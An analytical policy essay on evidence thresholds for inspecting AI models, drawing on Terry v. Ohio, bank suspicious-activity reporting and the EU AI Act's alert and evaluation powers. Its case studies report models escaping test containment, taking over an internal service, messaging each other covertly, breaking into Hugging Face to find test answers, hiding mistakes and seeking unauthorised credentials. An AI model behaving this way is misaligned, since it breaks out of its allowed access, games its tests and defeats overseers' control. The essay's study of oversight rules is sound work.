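*Terry* allows an officer to make a stop but never requires one. Warren wrote that it would have been "poor police work" for McFadden to ignore what he saw, but McFadden would not have violated *Terry* by walking away. A permissive rule makes sense where the main danger is that the state will interfere with innocent people.

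In AI safety, failing to audit may do more harm than auditing unnecessarily. A fault in a widely used model can harm people until someone finds it, whereas an unnecessary audit mainly takes money and staff time and reduces confidentiality somewhat. If a rule permits audits but never requires them, nobody has to justify ignoring strong evidence.

The person deciding may also have self-interested reasons not to investigate. In the earlier example, a $50,000 check was worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeded 1%. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss from a fault and its users the rest. The check would then be worthwhile to the developer only above 10%, so it would ignore the alert that raised the probability to 8%, even though the check would be well worth $50,000 once users' losses were counted.

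A duty to act would correct this, but it can also overcorrect. American banks have had such a duty for decades.

### What banks do when suspicion obliges them to act

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it has "knowledge, suspicion, or reason to suspect" unlawful activity, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025). It files the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* gives the deadline as 30 days after the bank detects the facts, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect.

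Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025 (about 13,000 a day), up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The review gives no overall hit rate, but it includes figures for five FBI programmes covering areas such as complex financial crime and terrorism. Subjects of those programmes appeared in about 20,000 of the year's reports, or roughly 0.4%. This figure understates the reports' value, because 464 agencies can search them and a report may become useful years later. At the US tax agency's criminal investigation arm, 11.7% of new investigations began with a filing under the bank secrecy laws, usually a suspicious activity report. So the reports start serious cases, although the great majority have no visible result.

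The rules give banks a reason to report too much. Suppose a report costs $500 to prepare, and failing to report a real crime costs the bank $50,000 on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. The bank then saves money by filing whenever the probability of a crime exceeds 1%. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that heavier fines can lead banks to report so many weak suspicions that investigators learn less from the reports.

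US officials have since tried to reduce the burden. In October 2025 they told banks that a transaction close to $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash, does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's announcement (2025) quoted a Treasury official who wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". None of this shows how many reports banks file only to protect themselves, and better detection may explain some of the growth in reports.

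The duty covers only the report, which takes little effort, and investigators can ignore it. The government needs stronger evidence to take a more intrusive step. Law enforcement agencies can ask thousands of financial institutions to search for a person's accounts, but only if they reasonably suspect, based on credible evidence, that the person has engaged in terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN counted 1,065 such requests in fiscal year 2025, concerning 6,883 people or organisations.

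An AI rule could combine duty and permission in the same way. After one specific, checkable signal, someone would have to send the developer written questions and try to reproduce the reported behaviour. If the evidence were stronger, officials could inspect logs or weights, but would have to give reasons if they chose not to. Officials and developers should be penalised for ignoring strong signals, not for every fault they miss, because fear of being punished for any missed fault drives over-reporting.

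### Who should decide

The New York monitor's figures show how much a verdict can depend on the reviewer. The table gives the share of police actions that each group of reviewers judged unlawful in the last quarter of 2025, as Denerstein reports it.

| Reviewer | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' immediate supervisors | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Local commands, inspecting themselves | 7% | 16% | 11% |
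| The department's internal audit section | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| The court's monitor | 9% | 24% | 25% |

The supervisors work alongside the officers they review, and they approve almost everything. The internal auditors' findings are now closer to the monitor's. *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) reports that the auditors used to find far fewer violations than the monitor's team did, and that they improved by working with it.

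Accurate findings did not always lead to action. In the first half of 2025, the internal auditors judged 305 stops unlawful. Local commands did nothing about 97 of them and rejected the auditors' finding in another 29. They formally disciplined officers in only eight cases.

A developer faces a similar choice of reviewers. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as reporting directly to the company's board, which keeps it independent of the managers whose work it examines. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets but is less independent than an outside firm. A company can also combine the two by employing its own chief auditor and hiring outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues note that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a team that audited once a year could miss two or three releases. Such a team would need the power to start an unscheduled review when a warning arrives.

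The next table compares five possible deciders. Its entries are judgements based on each decider's role, because nobody has measured how well they make this decision for AI models.

| Decider | Speed | Knowledge | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's on-call staff | Minutes to hours | See the alert and the logs first; may not know of complaints made elsewhere | Keep the product running and avoid trouble with colleagues |
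| Internal audit | Days to weeks | Broad access to company records; may lack AI specialists | Answers to the board, but the company pays its staff |
| Outside assessor | Days if access is already arranged; otherwise weeks | Can compare several developers; sees only what its contract allows | Protect its reputation, but also win the next contract |
| Regulator | Days to months | Can combine reports from many companies; often short of technical staff | Avoid blame for a disaster; may face political pressure |
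| Judge | Hours for an urgent order; months for a full review | Knows the law; relies on others for technical facts | Little stake in the result |

No single person or body is best placed to make every decision, so responsibility should pass from one to another as the inspection deepens. Only on-call staff can act fast enough to contain an immediate danger, so they should be able to restrict the model and preserve its records at once, but not to close a serious case on their own. Internal auditors or an outside assessor could decide whether to search the logs. A regulator should decide whether to demand access to the weights or suspend the model, and the developer should be able to challenge that decision before a judge.

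### Checks on the decision

Whoever decides to inspect should write down the reasons before the inspection begins. New York police officers handed in their accounts of stops after the shift, when they already knew what they had found. An inspector who first files a dated statement of the signal that raised suspicion, the suspected fault and the proposed step cannot later adjust the reasons to fit the result.

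The rule also needs a deadline, since an official could otherwise refuse an inspection by never deciding. The thirty-day deadline used for banks is far too long if the suspected fault is dangerous and the model is in constant use. A regulator could allow a day for urgent signals and two weeks for the rest.

A second person should review the reasons before any step that opens private records. New York's supervisors also reviewed stops and approved 98% of them, so the reviewer should not be on the team that wants the inspection or the team responsible for the product. A group can also make the decision together, as the EU's scientific panel does when it votes by majority on whether to issue a warning about a model.

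Decisions not to inspect also need a record, because they are where a dangerous fault is most likely to go unnoticed. US regulators do not require this of banks. The federal credit union regulator, NCUA (2025), published guidance stating that a bank need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, and that "a short, concise statement" will usually do if it chooses to. Banks had complained that examiners expected ever more paperwork. For an AI model, a few sentences on the signal and the reason for not pursuing it would be enough for a later reviewer to see whether the same excuse kept recurring.

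Someone must check that the records are complete. The NYPD Monitor estimates that New York officers failed to properly report more than 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18% of the total. Her team watched a sample of body-camera videos and looked for the matching reports. An auditor could similarly check whether each alert in a random sample of a model's alerts led to a recorded decision.

Regulators should publish how often their inspections find the suspected fault. But an inspector can raise that rate by examining only the most obvious cases, just as New York police officers could satisfy their commanders by making more stops. Regulators should therefore also publish how many serious faults were later found in models that someone had decided not to inspect.

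## The European Union's "reason to suspect" rule for AI models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets a panel of independent experts warn the regulator when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a serious risk. The wording resembles *Terry*'s, but the threshold restricts the regulator much less. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, whereas the EU regulator may question a developer and test its model without a warning from the panel.

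The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 2 August 2026, it gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU.

The table lists the main powers over models. The last row gives the Act's rule for AI systems, meaning products built on models.

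| Power | Who holds it | Evidence required | Must they use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | No |
| Information request (Article 91) | Commission | None, but the information must be necessary | No |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | AI Office | None, but its documents must be insufficient or it must be investigating systemic risk | No |
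| Order to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | Commission | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | No |
| Interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755) | Commission | Prima facie finding of an infringement, and urgency | No |
| Evaluation of an AI system (Article 79) | National authority | Sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Yes |

### How the panel raises an alert

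Under Article 90, a qualified alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. This is close to *Terry*'s requirement that an officer be able to state specific facts. Article 90 is stricter about timing, because the panel must write down its reasons before anyone acts on them.

The panel must suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", whereas McFadden, a police officer, suspected that Terry had a gun, which was either true or false. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so the panel might be certain that a model carries a 1% chance of disaster, or faintly suspect that it will almost certainly cause one. The Act does not specify how likely the harm must be or how strong the suspicion must be.

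The words "at Union level" exclude small harms. In the cost formula used earlier, they set a minimum for the loss, L, but not for the probability, p. A medical chatbot that leaked one hospital's records would probably not meet that minimum, however good the evidence.

The panel may also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the criteria for the systemic-risk class. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Such an alert concerns the model's legal category and does not require suspicion of wrongdoing.

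A police officer decides alone, but the panel can issue an alert only if a simple majority of all its members approve, under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, so an alert needs 31 votes. The panel may adopt a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline, and this could make a majority easier to reach. Members may start work on an alert whenever they like, but Regulation 2025/454 provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work on an unrequested alert is unpaid.

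The panel cannot gather evidence as easily as McFadden, who could keep watching his suspects. It can hold hearings, but it cannot demand documents from a developer. It must ask the Commission to do so, with the support of a third of its members. The expert in charge must show that the panel cannot do its task without the documents and that it is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The developer probably holds much of the evidence about a dangerous model, so the panel may need the AI Office's approval to get the facts it needs to warn that office.

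The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. It can delay the start of this period by asking for more information. Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" act. Recital 163 describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but it is part of the Act's explanatory preamble and is not binding.

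The AI Office therefore must make a decision on an alert but need not investigate it. It must give the panel reasons for refusing a request for documents, but Regulation 2025/454 does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. A later reviewer could find it hard to tell whether the AI Office had examined the evidence and found it weak or had been too busy to examine it.

The panel is not a neutral judge of the regulator either. Its members must be independent of AI developers, but the Commission appoints them, and the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat. One member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel advises the regulator, and its role does not include stopping unjustified inspections.

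### Questions that need no suspicion

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance, even if it has no grounds for suspicion. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer any relevant question without grounds for suspicion, much as a police officer can, but the developer must answer. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

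Others can also bring evidence to the AI Office, without needing a vote of the panel. Article 89 gives companies that build products on a model the right to complain about its developer. Like the panel, they have to describe the facts and give reasons. In July 2026, the European Commission announced that the AI Office had also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers.

### Testing a model without an alert

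Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert".

The "reason to suspect" threshold applies to the panel, which cannot inspect anything, and does not restrict the AI Office. The second ground mentions a panel alert only as an example, introduced by "in particular". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats the alert as a condition when it summarises this ground as applying where the panel issues one. The AI Office could open the same investigation after a news report, a whistleblower's message or a worrying answer to one of its own questions. If the panel fell one vote short of an alert, the AI Office could still read the panel's evidence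 and evaluate the model.

The law does restrict evaluations in other ways. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only after written information has proved inadequate, in line with the least-intrusive-means rule from *Royer*. This condition doesn't apply to investigations of systemic risk, but they can cover only models in the systemic-risk class. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

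A request for access to a model must state its purpose and reasons, which resembles the written question proposed earlier for audits. It must also set a deadline for the developer to provide access, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation.

Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can cover source code, weights, the computers that host the model and the ability to change the model's state while it is running. It may include, among other things, everything that the developer's own employees have. The regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the depth of access depends on the question. *Terry* made depth depend on the strength of the evidence as well. Under the EU rule, an evaluator with only one weak signal could ask for the weights if the question were ambitious enough.

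Regulation 2026/1755 also lets the Commission make a developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This is reasonable, because a developer that could see the tests might adjust its model to pass them. But it also removes the record of opened files recommended earlier for audits, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own. An independent body could keep that record and withhold it from the developer until the evaluation was over.

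### Orders and emergency measures

Article 93 is the first place where the Act explicitly sets a level of evidence. The Commission may tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". This is a higher standard than reason to suspect, though the Act does not specify how much higher.

The same article lets the Commission restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. This is the most drastic power but has the vaguest test, since the Act does not mention serious concern here and requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission may never use this power, because a developer can offer commitments to reduce a risk and the Commission can make them binding. Developers also have a strong reason to cooperate, since the Act allows a developer of a general-purpose model to be fined up to 3% of its worldwide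 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning a finding that holds on a first look at the evidence, before a full hearing. This finding is the closest equivalent in the EU rules to probable cause, and the measures it permits resemble an arrest.

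The finding must concern an infringement. If a model turned out to be dangerous although its developer had followed every rule, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead. The regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures, and a developer may receive the Commission's preliminary findings long after its product has left the market. Only then can it see the case file, and it normally gets at least 21 days to answer the findings.

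Developers can ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision. Unlike most people stopped by the police, a company that has had a product taken off the market or handed over its weights has the money and the motive to sue.

### Where suspicion creates a duty

Article 79 of the Act, which covers AI systems, uses suspicion differently. If a national authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. The wording follows EU product safety law, which has long treated dangerous toys and machines this way.

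The Act attaches no number to "sufficient reason" or "reason to suspect" and does not rank them, but they have different consequences. An authority that receives good evidence about a hiring tool must investigate, whereas the AI Office may close a qualified alert about the model underneath it. An official could avoid the duty to investigate by deciding that the reason is not yet sufficient, but others could dispute that judgment of the evidence.

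Article 79 is looser about scope than *Terry*, which limits a search to what the officer's suspicion justifies. An evaluation must check the system against every requirement that applies to it, not only the one that caused concern. A complaint about a hiring tool's treatment of older applicants could therefore lead to a review of its record-keeping and cybersecurity.

A rule that combined the two approaches would take the duty from Article 79 and the limit on scope from *Terry*.

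### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

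Accounts differ on which companies received which questions. Virkkunen said some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. She said more than 30 companies separately received questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports a broader description from a Commission spokesman, who said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had to answer questions about safety, security and training.

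Mätzler's account helps to reconcile them. He writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which sets out their duties on risk and security. The figure of more than 30 therefore probably covers everyone who received a request, and only some of them had to answer the security questions.

None of these requests required suspicion, but the Commission had it for some of them. Virkkunen said that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. Those are specific facts about particular companies that an official could state. The Commission chose who would receive the security questions partly based on what it did not know, and left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

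News reports also differ on whether the requests concerned particular incidents. In the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The August requests came soon afterwards, but Virkkunen named no recipients and described the questions as being about security practices in general. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the attacks. Five days later Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating them. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

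Virkkunen spoke about the requests on both of those days. In the passages that Constantin quotes or summarises, she said the first requests went to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She did not name the companies in her speech of 14 October.

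In November, the European Commission stated in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that the panel had contributed questions to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "recent loss-of-control incidents". The companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the breach affected the EU and explain what they had changed as a result.

The AI Office most likely sent a general round of requests in August and more specific questions to the two companies in the autumn. The date of the second round is uncertain because the dpa-AFX report implies that a request had gone out by 9 October, while the Commission says the panel contributed after its special meeting that day. The AI Office may have sent further questions later, or dpa-AFX may have been describing the August round.

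The specific questions would easily have met a reasonable-suspicion standard because they concerned known events at named companies. The panel helped write them without having to issue an alert. If a regulator is willing to listen, a few experts can influence an investigation more easily through informal advice than by winning 31 votes for an alert.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Constantin reports that the incidents happened during tests, and that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. Virkkunen, however, said on 9 October that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

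The lawyers have a serious argument, because the Act may not yet apply to a model that escapes while its developer is still building it. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

The Commission can point to two other provisions. The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that reaches another company's servers is operating in the real world. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt.

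Both points have weaknesses. The Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory, a definition that fits an accident poorly. The duty in Article 55 applies only to models the Act already covers, so it may extend to the development of a released model's next version but not to that of an entirely new model.

The exemption helps a developer much less if its escaped model was already on sale. Whatever the escaped model's status, the Commission could also ask a company about its containment methods, because they are relevant to the security of its released models. If a developer refused to answer, the EU's courts would have to decide whether it must.

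Whether the Act applies to a model matters more than the strength of any suspicion about it. A regulator cannot use even overwhelming evidence that a model is dangerous under the Act until the Act applies to that model. Police seldom have this problem, because criminal law covers people throughout their lives.

### No alert or evaluation so far

By early December 2026, no qualified alert or evaluation under Article 92 had become public. The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on an alert and consult it before any evaluation. The Board discussed AI incidents on 18 November, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions neither an alert nor an evaluation, and neither does the Commission's account of the panel's meeting five days later. These omissions suggest that there had been none, but they are not conclusive, because alerts are sent through a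 secure channel and the rules do not expressly require anyone to announce them.

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts for a year, until its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel that sends them until 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so nobody could have sent an alert for ten of those twelve months.

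Evaluations are limited by a shortage of people as well as evidence. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators have the skills to assess the most advanced models. The AI Office therefore has to choose its cases carefully, even though the law barely requires it to, and a reasoned alert from 31 experts could help.

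The AI Office is also still working out how outsiders should evaluate a model from inside a company. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asked experts how much access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, how they could widen an evaluation already under way, and who should settle disputes about its scope. The Office plans to discuss the answers at a workshop in January 2027.

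## How the threshold would have worked in the 2026 laboratory incidents

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to seal the models off from the internet.

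OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. The table follows the timeline in the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An AI agent exchanging messages through a shared internal service; internet access that the rules did not allow | No decision reported |
| June 27 | An alert about network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | The run need not stop |
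| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | Take the service offline and rebuild it; resume cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | No alert reported while the models were breaking into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public announcement of a breach | Ask, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert, then evidence linking OpenAI's models to the breach | Stop the test and tell Hugging Face |

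The incidents happened while the models were being tested, not in deployment. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to customers, but it ran with reduced safeguards in these tests.

OpenAI could already inspect its own models without anyone's permission, so a rule that only permits inspection, as *Terry* permits a stop, would have changed nothing inside the company. To have an effect there, the rule would have had to require OpenAI to act.

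### Late May: messages and internet access

The observation in late May would have counted as a signal under the tests proposed earlier because it described particular acts by a particular agent and staff could check it against the logs. The team had directly observed the forbidden internet access but did not yet know whether other agents were doing the same. Reasonable suspicion would have justified searching the shared service's records to find out.

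The search would probably have found a lot, since agents had been writing files to the service since April 20 and leaving messages for each other since May 12. The search might also have affected what the research model learned. OpenAI trained that model while the messages and internet access were available, and believes the training reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels.

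In May, hardly anyone could have foreseen a break-in at another company. The first message asked for a missing file, and OpenAI allowed some training runs limited access to the web, so the team could reasonably have suspected a configuration error. A duty to act on one specific signal would at least have required someone to ask which runs could reach the internet and who had allowed that access.

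### June 27: an alert with an explanation

On June 27 the responders learned that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. They may have been looking for an outside intruder, in which case tracing the activity to the company's own test would have answered their question. If they had been working from a written question about the models, such as "Are these agents using the service in ways the test does not allow?", they would have reached a different conclusion, because they already knew the answer was yes.

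The evidence amounted to reasonable suspicion, which warrants a short pause in testing and a search of the logs. The inspection steps set out earlier require probable cause for a suspension because suspending a deployed model cuts off its customers, whereas pausing a test mostly takes up researchers' time. If a pause cost $50,000, the 1% threshold calculated earlier for a check at that price would apply.

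If staff had been required to pause the run or justify continuing it to a second reviewer, that reviewer might have connected the alert with the observation in late May. The agents had gained administrator-level access only the evening before. A log search on June 27 could have found this access about a week before OpenAI did, and two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI might not have used the extra time well, given what it did after July 5.

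### July 5: the tests resume after two days

Late on July 4 the agents' heavy activity made the shared service unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found clear evidence that the agents had taken it over. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and just after midnight UTC on July 8 the agents reached the internet again.

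This evidence would have met even a probable-cause standard, which would have justified keeping the tests suspended while someone examined the models. OpenAI concentrated on repairing the service. According to its report, responders had identified the message exchange on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of it or its significance.

Investigators who had read the agents' messages in early July might have seen that agents looked for ways around the test when they could not solve a task. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. Repairing the service blocked one workaround but left those tasks in the test.

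A threshold would most plausibly have changed the outcome at this point. The models broke into Hugging Face while working on the cyber tests, so the breach of July 11 to 13 could not have happened as it did if the tests had stayed suspended for another week. But unless an inspection had also found the cause, the suspension might only have postponed a similar incident.

### July 16 to 20: OpenAI makes the connection

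When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, OpenAI knew that its models had attacked an internal service, but it reports no evidence at that stage linking them to Hugging Face. Suspecting them of the breach would have been close to a hunch. But searching its own network records for contact with Hugging Face would have taken so little effort that even very little evidence would have justified it.

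The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the hours between, agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's own systems. Stopping the runs led staff to search the records. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its breach. The search connected the agents to the breach, but only a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

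An outside inspector would have had even less chance of preventing the breach, because every earlier signal stayed inside OpenAI. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting escapes from a test environment, the government might have learned of the first internet access before the end of May, provided the team recognised it as an escape.

### Judging the decisions in hindsight

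OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The early signals seem more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI's timeline lists the alerts that preceded the breach, but not the number of similar alerts that weren't followed by one. Staff ignored strong evidence if they saw only three alerts like the one on June 27 that summer, but if they saw 3,000, a rule that required stopping a run for each one could have halted testing.

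Some evidence suggests that lesser misbehaviour was fairly common. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports cases going back to October 2025 in which models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use or uploaded files to public websites. These cases raise the base rate of models ignoring their limits, which was a reason to investigate sooner, though staff who had seen such cases pass without serious harm might understandably have expected the same in June.

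The estimate about the new monitoring has a related weakness, because detecting a known event is easier than detecting a new one. OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying this incident, and acknowledges that hindsight helped it search past runs for the same kinds of behaviour.

The June 27 decision was questionable mainly because a pause would have caused so little disruption. The breach does not prove that the decision was unreasonable, just as finding a gun does not justify a search under *Terry*. Resuming the tests on July 7 is harder to defend, because staff had by then confirmed that the models had taken over an internal system.

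The account of these decisions comes from OpenAI. The company brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved rather than how well the staff responded. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

Fried and Sabin write that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. If so, better containment would have done more good than any rule about suspicion. But the models got out partly through previously unknown flaws, and a laboratory still needs a rule for what to do when its containment fails.

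### What carries over to deployed models

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in the company's commercial products. The same alert should therefore raise less suspicion about a deployed model than about one tested without safeguards. Suppose 10% of models tested without safeguards have a serious fault, instead of the 0.1% assumed earlier for deployed models. The alert that raised the probability of a fault to about 8% for a deployed model would raise it to 91% for a model tested without safeguards.

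Inspecting a deployed model also has greater drawbacks, since a pause interrupts customers and a search of the logs can expose their conversations. Both differences are reasons to require more evidence before a deep inspection. But a fault in a widely used model can harm many more people, which is a reason to require less.

The organisational problems carry over more directly. Different people at OpenAI held different parts of the evidence, and the people who decided to resume testing did not have all of it. A company could make the same mistake with complaints about a chatbot, especially if one team handles complaints and another handles security alerts.

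OpenAI has also reported that a model deployed to its own staff took actions the company classed as misaligned. OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. In one of these, the model explored other computers without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees.

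Like the UK AI Security Institute's replay of the Mythos 5 attack, this was a narrow inspection based on known events. It could show whether the monitoring would catch those events again, but a small set of old cases provides little evidence about whether it would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Anthropic had no signal about its own models when it began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access.

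Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day, after finding transcripts that suggested a model had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, which involved six runs and the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. At first Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

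No alert or complaint would have led an inspector to these runs, so a strict requirement of individualized suspicion would not have permitted the search. OpenAI's disclosure was evidence about its own models and only context for Claude. The two companies' incidents also had different technical causes, since OpenAI's models had broken through barriers while Claude had used an open connection.

The search found a problem in about one run in 23,500, a far lower hit rate than in the weapon stops discussed earlier, where New York police found a weapon 3% of the time. But screening a record by program costs far less than having an officer stop a person, and these records came from tests that had no access to customer data. If finding each of the three incidents was worth $10 million, the invented loss used earlier, the search was worthwhile at any cost up to about $210 per run.

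Defenders of a suspicion threshold can reply that a shared test setup is itself a specific fact. Once Anthropic knew that one supplier's environment had an open connection, it had a concrete reason to check every other run in that environment, whatever the model. A similar case followed at Meta. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, recounts Meta's disclosure in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test. A regulator who knew of such a fault could reasonably question every developer that used the testing company's setup.

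The reply justifies only the later part of Anthropic's search. When the search began, nobody at Anthropic knew about the open connection. The only things the runs had in common were that they were cybersecurity tests and that the models might have had internet access. Like the high-crime area in *Wardlow*, these facts are context but not sufficient grounds by themselves. If possible internet access counted as individualized suspicion, an inspector could search almost any modern AI agent.

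Anthropic needed no grounds to search its own records. The threshold would matter if a regulator wanted to order the same search at a company that had not volunteered. The European Commission could at least send that company information requests, which require no suspicion.

### OpenAI's autumn pause and halt system

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed what its staff must do when they are unsure whether a security alert is real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes automated monitoring that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models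 use to produce their output.

This rule requires staff to have a reason to continue, whereas on June 27 they had apparently required a reason to stop. It is also stricter than the rule for police stops, which end when there are no longer grounds for suspicion. If the 30-minute rule had applied to the alert on July 19, staff would have paused the test before the agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's systems that afternoon.

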